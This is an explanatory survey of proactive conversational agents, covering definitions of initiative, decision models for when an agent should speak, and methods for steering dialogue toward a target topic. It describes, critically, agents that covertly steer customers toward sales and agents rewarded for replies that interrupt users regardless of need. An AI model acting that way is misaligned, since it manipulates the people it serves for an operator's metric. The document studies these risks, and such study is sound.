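# Proactive conversational agents and the risks of optimising dialogue for engagement

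## Reactive, proactive and deliberative agents

A conversational agent is a computer program that talks with people in ordinary written or spoken language. Most such programs respond only when a person addresses them. One that also pursues only what the user has asked for is a reactive chatbot. A proactive conversational agent makes some of the choices itself. It may bring up a topic, work toward a goal that the user never mentioned, or message someone first. Researchers have built proactive agents to haggle over prices, raise money for charity, recommend films and comfort people in distress, using much the same techniques for each.

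A conversation consists of turns, each of which is one party's contribution before the other takes over. In current systems, a language model writes the agent's turns. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it composes a reply by predicting one word after another. The operator is the company or person that deploys the agent to the public. It places its own instructions in front of every conversation ("you are the assistant of a furniture shop; mention the spring sale"), usually where the user cannot see them.

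An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next move from the conversation so far. Engineers seldom write the whole rule by hand. Instead, they use a training procedure that aims to maximise a reward, which is a number assigned to the agent's behaviour. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the developers then adjust the language model until its replies score well. This procedure has no safeguard for qualities that the reward does not measure.

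### Two definitions of proactivity

Dialogue researchers borrowed the term "proactivity" from workplace research. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, summarise proactive behaviour in that field as self-initiated, focused on the future and intended to improve a situation or prevent a problem. The term is used more loosely in computing. Zargham and colleagues complain that people apply it to simple reminders and recommendation systems, which work quite differently from a system that anticipates what its user is trying to do.

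*A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023), the first survey of the field, is the usual reference for proactivity in conversation. It defines an agent's proactivity as the capability "to create or control the conversation by taking the initiative" and by anticipating the effects on itself or on the human user. In one of its examples, an agent steers a chat about music towards K-pop and then towards the group Blackpink, a target the user does not know about. Other agents bargain over the price of second-hand goods, persuade people to donate, volunteer useful facts during a booking, or ask what an ambiguous question meant.

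*Goal Awareness for Conversational AI*, a tutorial by Deng, Lei and colleagues, breaks proactivity into anticipation, initiative and planning. Anticipation is the result the dialogue is meant to reach, initiative is the ability to make moves toward it, and planning is the arrangement of those moves into a sequence. In the music example, arriving at Blackpink is the anticipation, the route through K-pop is the plan, and each nudge along the route is an act of initiative. The survey used "anticipation" slightly differently, to mean foreseeing effects on people. An agent can have a goal for the conversation, as the tutorial's definition requires, without estimating how pursuing it will affect the person it is talking to.

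Under either version, the goal can be anyone's. The survey's abstract refers to goals "from the system side". In a later paper by an overlapping group, *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2024) grade proactive agents on intelligence, adaptivity (good timing and pacing) and civility (respect for the user's boundaries). An agent that scores low on all three, and so shows little consideration for the user, is still proactive, though it is a bad proactive agent. They also warn that a target chosen only by the seller can erode users' trust.

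Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, draw the line elsewhere. They define a single action, where the 2023 survey defined a capability, and they judge the action against whatever the user's request, or a rule fixed in advance, already settled. An action other than silence counts as a proactive service intervention if it meets four conditions:

1. The system itself introduces something that the instruction did not entail, such as an occasion to help, a moment to act, a subgoal, a step to gather information or a commitment to act in the outside world.
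2. It had a real alternative: it could have kept silent, simply completed the task as specified, or done something else.
3. It selected the action from its beliefs about the user's objective, the situation and the consequences.
4. Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a task that the two share.

Tang and colleagues call an agent's behaviour proactive only if the agent could have stayed silent. Their definition excludes choosing the wording of an answer the user requested, or the search path that leads to it. It also excludes an alarm that a protocol obliges the system to raise, because the system has nothing to decide. They point out that many dialogue experiments give the system a turn and measure what it does with it, so those experiments test where an agent leads the conversation but not whether it should have spoken. In a chat window that requires a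 reply to every message, the closest an agent can come to silence is to answer without adding anything.

The two definitions classify a covert sales bot differently. Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's assistant how to return a lamp. The operator has trained the assistant's policy on a single reward, the number of warranties sold, and instructs it to explain the procedure and then steer the conversation toward an extended warranty without disclosing that aim. Under the 2023 definition, the assistant is a proactive agent, and possibly a skilful one, because it takes control of the conversation and chooses its moves by their likely effect on the customer. It also meets Tang and colleagues' conditions about initiative, alternatives and beliefs, but it fails their condition about the objective, because the number of sales does not measure benefit to the customer. It would fail even if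 a particular customer were glad of the warranty.

Secrecy is irrelevant to that failure, since a bot that announced its commission at the outset would also fail if the commission were its only objective. A bot that hid its purpose but gave a little weight to customers' long-run satisfaction would pass, because the objective need only *include* an endorsed benefit, and the definition sets no minimum share. The condition therefore screens out agents whose objectives include no such benefit, but it does not screen out dishonest agents.

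Tang and colleagues' narrower concept is the useful one for someone building an assistant, and they state that their subject is service. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, similarly define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour meant to address a user's needs without an explicit request. Such definitions are awkward for studying risk because they exclude the agents most in need of study. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, kept initiative separate from service. They listed "pro-activeness", meaning goal-directed behaviour that takes the initiative, among the basic properties of a software agent. They put "benevolence", the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and always try to do what others ask, on a separate list of further attributes that researchers sometimes discuss.

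A proactive conversational agent is a dialogue system that chooses to introduce a topic, a subgoal or a moment of contact that the user's request did not settle. This definition uses Tang and colleagues' idea of measuring initiative against the request, and leaves the agent's purpose as a separate question to investigate.

### What deliberation adds

An agent can take initiative, for example by occasionally changing the subject, without having a strategy. The terms for describing strategy come from agent theory, a branch of AI that flourished in the 1980s and 1990s. Wooldridge and Jennings defined a deliberative agent as one that contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and decides what to do by logical, or roughly logical, reasoning over that model. They contrasted it with reactive architectures, such as those of the robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT from layers of simple behaviours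 with no central model. "Reactive" in that literature describes how a machine reaches its decisions, so a reactive agent can still speak first.

The best-known account of such an agent's internal state is the belief-desire-intention model. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) argues for the model using the example of air traffic control. A system that sequences arriving aircraft needs beliefs, a stored and updated picture of winds and positions, because no single sensor reading reveals the whole situation. It needs desires, the objectives it has been given and their priorities, which may conflict. It also needs intentions, though the reason is less obvious. A system that recalculated its best course of action at every moment would still be calculating as the aircraft moved, and one that always completed its plans would sometimes follow an outdated one. Rao and Georgeff therefore propose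 that the system store its chosen course of action as an intention, keep to it by default, and reconsider it only when something significant changes.

The same three parts apply to a conversation. A tutoring agent might have the belief that a pupil confuses area with perimeter, the aims of correcting this and keeping the lesson short, and the intention to set two drawing exercises followed by a test question. If the pupil makes a joke, the agent can respond and then return to the exercises because its intention persists.

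Designers must decide how firmly an agent should hold an intention, and Rao and Georgeff distinguish several degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitment. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and gives up the commitment when they undercut it. An open-minded agent will also give it up when its desires change. Suppose a sales agent is offering a warranty to a customer with a complaint, and she mentions that she is moving abroad next week. A blindly committed agent keeps promoting the warranty. A single-minded agent stops because it no longer believes a sale is possible. An open-minded agent might have stopped earlier, when resolving her complaint became more important to it than the sale.

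Few agents built on language models are deliberative in the strict sense of 1995, since they have no symbolic model of the world that anyone could inspect. In the looser sense that matters for dialogue, a deliberative agent holds a goal over time and chooses its present moves by their expected later effects. Training can teach a model to do this. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply and scores each whole conversation against an overarching goal. The reward for the reply is the expected value of R\*(t | g), where t is the complete conversation, g is the goal, and the expectation runs over the possible continuations. A clarifying question would score poorly on its own because it answers nothing, but it can score very well if it leads to a better answer two turns later. If the goal were a sale, the same method would favour a compliment that makes the sale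 more likely ten minutes later.

Deliberation and proactivity can occur separately. An assistant that spends an hour planning how to carry out a detailed request deliberates a great deal, but it did not choose the task. An assistant that warns of an immediate hazard can be proactive with hardly any planning.

### Autonomy, memory and speaking first

Writers often confuse proactivity with other things that capable agents do, most commonly autonomy. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) uses "autonomy" for an agent's ability to act without supervision, and "proactivity" for its deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. An agent can have either without the other. For example, an agent that rewrites a large program overnight on instruction is highly autonomous but reactive. An agent that can only offer advice, with no power to carry it out, may still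 be proactive. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that current agents plan, call tools and check their own progress over long tasks, yet most start work only when triggered by something external, such as a request, a schedule or an event. Oh and colleagues likewise describe current research and deployment as largely reactive.

Proactivity does not require memory either. Tang and colleagues observe that a system that searches years of a user's history only when told to is still reactive, and that a warning based on what is happening now may use no history at all. Memory affects how well an agent can guess what the user needs and how much personal information is at stake.

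Whether an agent is proactive does not depend much on who opens the conversation. An alarm clock can start an interaction without being proactive, and an agent can take the initiative in the middle of a conversation that the user began. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), a study of voice agents, accordingly counts initiative at any relevant moment of an exchange as proactive. For agents that sell or teach, initiative during the conversation matters more than opening it, since the user has already come to talk.

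### Hard cases

A reminder that the user set for eight o'clock is not proactive under either definition. Tang and colleagues use this example, in which the rule fixes the time and leaves the system nothing to choose. The reminder becomes proactive if the agent infers at eight that the user is driving and delays it by twenty minutes, because the agent has then decided the timing, even though the content is still the user's.

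The definitions differ on whether clarifying questions are proactive. If someone searches for "ACL", a system may ask whether they mean the Association for Computational Linguistics or the AFC Champions League. The 2023 survey counts all such questions as proactive. Tang and colleagues count a clarifying question only if the answer would change what the system does next and no protocol required the system to ask it. A booking form read aloud ("For what date? For how many people?") therefore does not qualify, which seems right, since the form's designer made every decision in advance.

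The question that some chatbots add to the end of every answer, offering a summary, a table or a further topic, is harder to classify. If the operator's instructions require it each time, the initiative is the operator's. The agent has made no choice, and on Tang and colleagues' reading the behaviour is automation. The user would see the same question if no instruction mentioned it and the model had learned to add it because longer conversations earned more reward in training. If the model now adds such questions where they are most likely to draw a reply, the agent is steering the conversation, and the 2023 definition covers it. Tang and colleagues' definition still excludes it, but this time because a longer conversation is not by itself a benefit the user endorses.

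A message that arrives after three days of silence, such as "I was thinking about what you told me," is similarly hard to classify. If a fixed rule sends it to every user after seventy-two hours, it is automation, even though the user never asked for it, because Tang and colleagues measure initiative against any preset rule and do not specify who must have set it. This is a weakness in the definition, since their example is a timer set by the user, and a timer set by the operator is different for the person receiving the message. If the agent instead decides from past conversations whom to write to and when, it is taking the initiative. Whether the message is a service then depends on its purpose. A runner who asked for encouragement before a race may welcome it, but a system that sends it because it is rewarded for return visits lacks that justification.

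The last case is a tutor that withholds an answer. A pupil asks for the solution to question four and receives a hint. The tutor looks reactive because it spoke only when addressed, but it replaced the pupil's goal of getting the solution with the goal of working it out. It could have given the solution, and chose not to because of a belief about what the pupil would learn. This counts as initiative under both definitions, but the outcome may not be user-endorsed. A user-endorsed outcome is one the user would still approve of on reflection, regardless of what they click or say in the moment. An adult who signed up to learn statistics would probably approve of the hint by the end of the course, but a fourteen-year-old with homework due in the morning might never approve of it. Tang and colleagues' definition depends on endorsement but does not specify when the user must give it or how to tell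 whether they have.

A reader could settle few of these cases from a transcript alone, because the deciding facts lie outside it. Those facts suggest three questions to ask about any proactive agent.

An agent's goal may come from the user, the operator or a third party, such as an advertiser or a school. Ferreira distinguishes the owner, who keeps an agent running and can shut it down, from the principal, on whose behalf it acts. A vendor can be the owner while a customer is the principal, and their interests may differ.

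In the standard formulation of target-guided dialogue, the research task behind the Blackpink example, the agent knows the target but the user does not. This is harmless in a chat about pop music, but it could harm the user when the target is a purchase.

An operator may sincerely describe an agent as helpful but train it on a metric that measures something else. Tang and colleagues hold that designers should treat trust, engagement and acceptance as observations to interpret, and should not automatically maximise them. Acceptance data, for example, shows how people respond when the agent speaks, but not whether they needed help when it stayed silent. An agent rewarded for the rate at which people accept its offers will learn to make them when people find it easy to say yes, and may pass over those who would have gained most.

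## Deciding when to speak

An agent that can speak unprompted has to judge whether a message is worth the person's attention. It can usually stay silent, ask a question, offer help or take action itself, but it seldom has complete information about what the person needs. Researchers use the term mixed-initiative interaction for systems in which either the person or the system can take control of what happens next.

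### Weighing help against interruption

The standard analysis is Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which describes LookOut, an assistant that Microsoft researchers had added to the Outlook email program. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that she would want to check her calendar or schedule an appointment. The researchers had trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked whether she wanted an appointment. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in the details for her to correct.

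Horvitz derived the cut-off points from expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Let *benefit* be how much better off the user is for receiving help she wants, and *harm* how much worse off she is for receiving help she does not want. If p is the probability that she wants it, acting gains p × benefit on average and loses (1 − p) × harm. The two balance at the threshold

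p\* = harm / (harm + benefit)

If unwanted help does three times as much harm as wanted help does good, the system should act only when the estimated probability that the user wants help is above 75%.

Horvitz pointed out that the threshold rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because unwanted help then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing help then does more harm. The system can also ask whether the user wants help. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but asking a user who does want help is usually less useful than helping. This creates two thresholds, one between silence and asking and another between asking and acting. LookOut's users could set both themselves.

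Help can come too early even when users want it. Horvitz timed how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling tools, and found that they took longer with longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut delayed its offers to match. If the user ignored a question, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### Hidden needs and the value of waiting

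Tang and colleagues extend this analysis to agents built on language models. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for making a series of choices when some important facts are hidden. They offer it as a way to analyse agents and do not assume that existing agents perform the calculation.

The hidden facts make up the user's state, which has five parts:

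- the surroundings and the progress of the task
- the user's goals and preferences
- what she needs and how urgently
- how busy and interruptible she is
- the long-term outcomes she would endorse

The agent holds a belief about this state, meaning a probability for each possibility, and updates it after every new observation or response. Each action has a mode (silent, ask, assist or act), some content and a means of delivery. Assisting means offering something the user can refuse, such as a suggestion or a draft. Acting means changing something outside the conversation, for example by spending money.

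The value of one step is its benefits minus its costs:

r = B(task) + β·B(long-term) − λ₁·C(interruption) − λ₂·C(question) − λ₃·C(error) − λ₄·C(privacy)

B(task) is the immediate benefit to the task, and B(long-term) is a later benefit that the user endorses. The error term covers mistaken actions and the work of undoing them. The Greek letters are weights that the designer must choose. The agent rules out unauthorised actions before comparing the rest, so the costs do not include permission.

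The agent then compares its best permitted intervention with silence:

Δ = (value of the best intervention) − (value of silence)

The agent intervenes only if Δ, the value of intervening minus the value of staying silent, is greater than zero. If the two values are equal, it stays silent. Both values include everything the agent expects to follow, with later rewards counting for less. Silence can have a high value because the agent may learn more and speak later. Sending a helpful message now can be a mistake if it would help more in an hour.

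Tang and colleagues judge a question's value by what the agent could do with the answer. If no possible answer would change the agent's beliefs, permissions or later choices, the question has no informational value, though it may still be polite.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant is watching someone fill in a tax form, and p is the probability that she is stuck. Help is worth 10 if she needs it and nothing otherwise. Interrupting her to give it costs 4 either way. A question costs 1 and reveals whether she needs help, after which the agent helps only if she does. If silence is worth 0, the other two options are worth:

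- Speaking: 10p − 4
- Asking: p(10 − 4) − 1 = 6p − 1

| Probability of need | Silence | Asking | Speaking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | −3 | Silence |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Asking |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.4 | 5 | Speaking |

Asking is better than silence when 6p − 1 > 0, or p > 1/6. Speaking is better than asking when 10p − 4 > 6p − 1, or p > 3/4. Silence is therefore best when p is below 1/6, asking when p is between 1/6 and 3/4, and speaking when p is above 3/4.

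Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, their Proposition 1. They write the value of each option i as a straight line, uᵢ + p·dᵢ, where uᵢ is its value when there is no need and dᵢ is how much that value rises as need becomes certain. The best option at any p is the one whose line is highest, so the choice can change only where two lines cross:

p = (uᵢ − uⱼ) / (dⱼ − dᵢ)

The lines for silence (u = 0, d = 0) and asking (u = −1, d = 6) cross at 1/6, and those for asking and speaking (u = −4, d = 10) cross at 3/4. The lines for silence and speaking cross at 2/5, but this doesn't matter because asking is better than both there. If the designer ranks the options by how intrusive or risky they are, and the lines never become less steep along the ranking, then the agent can only move toward more intrusive or risky options as the probability of need rises. The proposition does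 not assume that asking, assisting and acting always fall in that order, since a long questionnaire may be more of a nuisance than a short hint.

The decision depends on how disruptive an interruption would be as well as on the probability of need. Suppose the woman is working to a deadline and an interruption counts as a loss of 8. Speaking is now worth 10p − 8 and asking 2p − 1, so the threshold for asking moves to 1/2 and the threshold for speaking to 7/8. If there is a 40% chance that she is stuck, the agent should ask when she has time to spare and stay silent when she is working to a deadline.

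Waiting can also change the answer. Suppose, with the original figures, that her behaviour will show within a few minutes whether she is stuck, but that help will then be worth only 9. Silence is now worth 5p, because the agent can still help later. Asking is never worth more than this, and speaking is worth more only when p is above 4/5. The agent has no reason to ask, since it can learn the same thing by waiting.

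### An agent rewarded for replies

Now suppose that the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the user replies to one of its messages, and no penalty for interrupting her. If the chance of a reply is q, the expected reward is q for speaking and 0 for staying silent. The agent therefore speaks whenever there is any chance of a reply, even when the user certainly needs no help. When choosing between a question and a statement, it picks whichever is more likely to get a reply.

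A fixed penalty for each message would make the agent speak less often, but it would not make the agent speak when users need it. If a reply were worth 1 and the penalty were 0.2, the agent would speak whenever the chance of a reply was above one in five. A lonely person who answers everything would hear from it constantly, while someone with an urgent problem who rarely answers might hear nothing. An agent that planned further ahead might send fewer messages to avoid driving people away, but only to protect its future replies. A user's need would affect the agent's choice only to the extent that it helped predict whether she would answer.

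### What interruptions cost

The values in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 34 finance professionals who used the language model GPT-4o to value a company. They distinguished intrinsic load, the mental effort the task itself requires, from extraneous load, the effort added by how information is presented, such as sorting useful material from clutter. They estimated both from the transcripts, so they didn't have to interrupt people to ask how hard they were working.

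People who used more of the model's content tended to produce better work, but extraneous load (clutter in the conversation) went with worse work. Both associations were stronger among less experienced professionals. Extraneous load was about three times as strongly associated with quality as intrinsic load was. The strongest predictor of decline was the model switching to a different part of the task unprompted. These are associations between estimated quantities, so the clutter may not have caused the poor work. People who were already struggling may have had more confused conversations.

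Once either party's messages became hard to follow, they tended to stay that way. An unnecessary suggestion may therefore burden the user beyond the time it takes to read, because they have to keep track of the new topic as well as the old one.

Lepine and colleagues review earlier studies in which proactive programming assistants reduced the time people spent interpreting information but disrupted their work more often. In these studies, pauses were also an unreliable sign that someone wanted help, since the person might be reading or planning. Offers of help worked better at natural breaks, such as the end of a subtask.

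Questions can also do harm later. In *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024) review experiments in which a poor clarifying question during a web search made people less likely to engage with better questions afterwards. The cost of 1 in the worked example would then be too low for a bad question, because it leaves out this effect. Language models of that period wrote good clarifying questions when told to, but were poor at planning when to ask them.

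People also differ in how much initiative they will accept from an agent. Zargham and colleagues note that users typically prefer a system to start with little proactivity and become more proactive as they get used to it. An agent that interrupts freely at first to learn what each user will tolerate therefore does most of its experimenting when users are least tolerant.

### Choosing a moment in a group chat

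In a conversation between two parties, each usually knows when the other has finished, but turn-taking in group chat is less orderly. In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a language model could predict who would speak next. When a message addressed a particular person, GPT-4o named the next speaker correctly about 70% of the time. When anyone could answer, as with 95% of the messages in their collection of chats, it was right 12% of the time, no better than chance.

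Researchers in one study concluded that people join a conversation largely for reasons that the transcript does not show. To find those reasons, they had 24 volunteers chat in groups of three, then go back through each conversation and explain why they had spoken or held back. The most common consideration was whether a remark was relevant to what the volunteers knew or cared about. Others included supplying missing information and leaving room for quieter members.

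Liu and colleagues turned these considerations into a procedure with five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A new message, or ten seconds of silence, starts the process.
2. **Retrieval.** The system looks up stored memories that resemble the latest message, favouring those it has used recently.
3. **Thought formation.** The language model writes several short candidate remarks, which Liu and colleagues call thoughts. Some are quick reactions and others draw on the memories.
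4. **Evaluation.** The model lists reasons for and against making each remark, then scores it from 1 to 5 for how strongly a participant would want to say it. The score grows by 2% for each step that the agent has been silent.
5. **Participation.** If anyone may speak, the agent makes its highest-scoring remark, provided the score reaches a set threshold. Otherwise it stays silent or, with a preset probability, offers a quick reaction. A separate threshold governs interruptions.

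Ten people watched 50 pairs of simulated conversations between AI agents, and 82% of the time they preferred this method to one based on predicting the next speaker. The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also composed their messages differently.

Liu and colleagues put the agent into the messaging program Slack, where twelve people in six pairs talked with three versions of it for ten minutes each. Six people liked a moderately active version best, four preferred one that talked almost constantly, and two preferred one that spoke only when its score was high. Seven rated that last version the worst. The sample was small, and ratings differed little on most measures. The participants were also chatting about hobbies and travel, so interruptions did little harm, but the same talkativeness could annoy someone trying to work out what a company is worth.

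Unlike Tang and colleagues' Δ, the score estimates how much a human participant would want to make the remark, with no separate estimate of what the listeners would gain or lose. The score rises the longer the agent has been quiet, so the agent becomes more likely to speak whether or not anyone needs it to. That may suit a sociable companion, but it is a poor rule for an assistant whose user is busy.

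### Messages planned for later

Another difficulty is that an agent's reason for writing may disappear if it waits hours or days to make contact. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions that she has an interview the next day. The agent plans to wish her luck in the morning, and a simple timer would send that message even if she reported that evening that the interview was off.

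Yang's system keeps a queue of plans that it can revise at any time. A "Send" entry stores the wording of a message due shortly. A "Reconsider" entry stores only a time at which to decide whether to write, so the agent does not compose anything before it knows the circumstances. When the user writes, the agent can keep, change, postpone or cancel each entry separately. It checks every message against the latest conversation before sending it. If the user writes again while the language model is working out a plan, the system discards that plan and starts again.

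A periodic signal, which Yang calls a dialogue pacemaker, gives the agent further chances to message the user when the user has written nothing and the queue is empty. The agent can stay silent each time. Yang adds an optional limit on silence for users who do not want the conversation to lapse. Once that limit is reached, the agent must send a message at the next permitted opportunity.

The limit overrides Tang and colleagues' rule, since the agent must write even when silence would be better. A user who has asked for regular contact may have good reason to want this. If an operator imposed the same limit to increase return visits, it would work as an automatic reminder to come back. Yang demonstrates the system with a prototype and an example conversation, which show how the mechanism works but not how people would react to the messages.

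### A product that makes suggestions unprompted

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that people use through a chat window. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta designed it to be more proactive and run longer than a typical chatbot.

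Muse has at least two reasons to take the initiative. The first is that it may need the user's input on a task. Kantra (2026) reports in *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* that, according to Meta, Muse can keep working after the user closes the app and return when it needs a decision. The second is that it may remember something useful. Meta says Muse can make suggestions unprompted and act on details a person mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or suggest a menu for their dinner party.

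Muse has a much stronger case for interrupting when it needs a decision from the user. She set the task and Muse cannot finish it without her, so the probability that she needs the interruption is close to 1. A saved recipe is weaker evidence of need, because people save many recipes they never cook. The reasoning in the worked example implies that Muse should usually wait for a better sign or ask a brief question before drawing up a list.

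How often Muse makes suggestions depends on what its policy rewards. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* noted Meta's statement that the product contains no advertising, which removes one motive for excessive contact. That statement leaves open how heavily the policy penalises interruptions, and users could not work this out from the messages they receive.

Axios reports that users can customise how Muse communicates. When an agent takes the initiative, control over timing matters as much as control over style. LookOut's users could adjust how confident it had to be before it spoke, or switch to a manual mode so that it acted only when they clicked its icon. Yang's design requires the agent to respect quiet hours and limits on how often it writes, and lets users cancel any contact it has planned.

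## Leading a conversation to a chosen topic or goal

A proactive agent must choose what to talk about as well as when to speak. The simplest reason to change the subject is that the current one has run out. *StalemateBreaker* (Li, Mou and colleagues, 2016) described a chatbot for that situation. The chatbot checked each user message against nearly a hundred patterns, such as "Errr", that suggest a person has nothing more to say. When it found one, it searched the last four messages for names of people, places or things. It looked up related names in a database mined from the search logs of the Chinese company Baidu, then searched nearly 10 million recorded exchanges for replies that mentioned those names. It ranked these replies by how well they fitted the conversation.

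If a user had mentioned a Korean singer and then typed "Errr", such a program might have brought up the group Blackpink, but any other related name would have worked too, because the program only had to keep the conversation going. Li, Mou and colleagues wrote that industrial systems should "always try to attract users for commercial purposes" unless the user explicitly ends the session.

### A target the user does not know

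In target-guided dialogue, the agent has a destination from the start. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation*, gave the task its formal definition, which Deng and colleagues' 2023 survey also uses. Only the agent knows the target, t. The conversation begins on an arbitrary topic, and at each turn the agent uses the messages so far to produce the next one. Its messages should meet two requirements:

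- **Transition smoothness:** each message is natural and appropriate at that point in the conversation.
- **Target achievement:** the conversation eventually reaches t.

In the 2019 version t is a single word, and the agent succeeds when either party mentions it or a similar word.

The two requirements conflict. Suppose the target is Blackpink and the user says she was listening to music while she cooked. "Do you like Blackpink?" reaches the target immediately but is abrupt. "What were you cooking?" follows smoothly but gets no closer to the target. A compromise is to move from music to K-pop and then to Blackpink.

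### Moving closer one keyword at a time

Tang, Zhao and colleagues had no recordings of people secretly steering a conversation, so they trained their system on about 9,000 ordinary chats and added the steering as a rule. At each turn, the system:

1. extracts the keywords from the latest message
2. estimates which keywords would be likely to come next in an ordinary chat
3. discards every candidate that is not strictly closer to the target than the current keyword
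4. takes the likeliest candidate left and retrieves a reply that suits both that keyword and the conversation.

The system measures closeness with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists is higher for more similar words, so the rule is:

cos(next keyword, t) > cos(current keyword, t)

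In one example the target is "dance" and the current keyword is "basketball", with a closeness of 0.47. The system may move to "party", which is closer, at 0.62, but not to "sport", although "sport" would be natural to mention. If the target were "Blackpink" and the current keyword were "music", with a closeness of 0.4, the same rule would allow "K-pop" at 0.8 and exclude "guitar" at 0.3.

The best version reached its target within eight turns in 75% of 500 conversations with another chatbot, taking 4.2 turns on average. A similar chatbot with no steering did so 9.8% of the time. In 50 conversations with people, the steered system succeeded 76% of the time, and people rated its smoothness at 3.40 out of 5, against 3.26 for the unsteered one. In this small test, steering did not noticeably make the conversation worse.

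The rule looks only one step ahead, and related words do not always make a sensible change of subject. With the target "listen", the system answered a user who had been talking about sport with "Oh really? What kind of music? Listen to classical." About a fifth of the chosen keywords also never appeared in the conversation, because the retrieved replies did not contain them. *Dynamic Knowledge Routing Network For Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation* (2020) addressed this by also requiring the reply itself to contain either the chosen keyword or one even closer to the target.

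### Following a path through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database of facts, each of which links two things, as "performs" might link Blackpink to K-pop. An agent that changes the subject can give the user such a link as its reason. *Proactive Human-Machine Conversation with Explicit Conversation Goals* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) used a graph of about 3.6 million facts about films and film stars, and defined a conversation's goal as a path, [start] → topic A → topic B. In the running example, the path would be [start] → K-pop → Blackpink. Half of the paper's paths followed a direct link, and the other half joined two things with a property in common, such as two films by the same director.

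To collect examples, Wu and colleagues put paid volunteers in pairs. In each pair, a leader received the path and the relevant facts, while a follower saw only the conversation. The resulting dataset, DuConv, contains almost 30,000 Chinese dialogues from which models could learn to imitate the leaders.

The best model then led 100 conversations with people. It covered both topics and used the facts well in 43% of them, and reached neither topic in 21%. Wu and colleagues suggested that the models failed because they had no explicit policy for the conversation as a whole. The models were given a path but still chose each reply separately, and could not account for how a question now might make the next topic easier to introduce.

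### Why a distant goal changes the next move

Planning methods usually treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, a simpler relative of the model described earlier for deciding when to speak. The state is the conversation so far, the agent's action is its next move, and the user's reply produces the next state. Rewards may arrive at any turn, but often the only large one comes at the end. The agent tries to maximise the expected total:

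G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one turn later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward is worth for each turn of delay. With γ = 0.9, a success worth 100 five turns away is now worth 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59.

Suppose that mentioning Blackpink immediately has a 30% chance of starting a conversation about the group, and that five turns of chat about the user's favourite songs would raise the chance to 80%. The immediate attempt is worth 30. The chat brings no reward itself, but a success five turns later is worth 59, so chatting first is worth 0.8 × 59, or about 47, and the agent chats. With γ = 0.7, the later success is worth only about 17, even before allowing for the chance of failure, so the agent mentions Blackpink immediately. In this sense, an agent has a long-term goal when the goal's value is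 large enough to change the agent's actions many turns earlier.

Some designers subtract a penalty for each turn instead. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for success and deducts 0.001 per turn, so a success after eight turns still earns 0.992. The penalty is so small that even a lot of small talk is worthwhile if it makes success slightly more likely.

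### Choosing strategies with a small planner

A large language model can steer a conversation to a target named in its instructions without special training. *Large Language Model Powered Conversational Agents* (Deng, 2024), a set of course slides, summarises tests in which such models reached targets well but changed the subject too aggressively. *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* (Li, Li and Kong, 2026) reports the same pattern. On one English dataset, a version of the Qwen language model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) missed the target only 3.8% of the time, but it tended to force the target into the conversation.

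Li, Li and Kong's system has about a hundredth as many parameters as the large model. It predicts subjects and actions for several turns ahead, such as recommending a song, playing it and saying goodbye, and uses the predictions to write the next message. It missed the target 19.8% of the time but scored much better on dialogue quality. Those quality scores are largely based on how many words a reply shares with one a person wrote at the same point. Good replies that use different words therefore also score lower, so the large model may be less clumsy than the scores suggest.

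Another approach trains a small model to choose the strategy and uses a large model to write the messages. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a planner of this kind, called PPDPP. At each turn, PPDPP picks one strategy from a list that experts drew up in advance. A table matches that strategy to an instruction, which the large model follows when it writes the message. If the target topic were Blackpink, the list might include asking about the user's taste, comparing two styles of music and naming the group.

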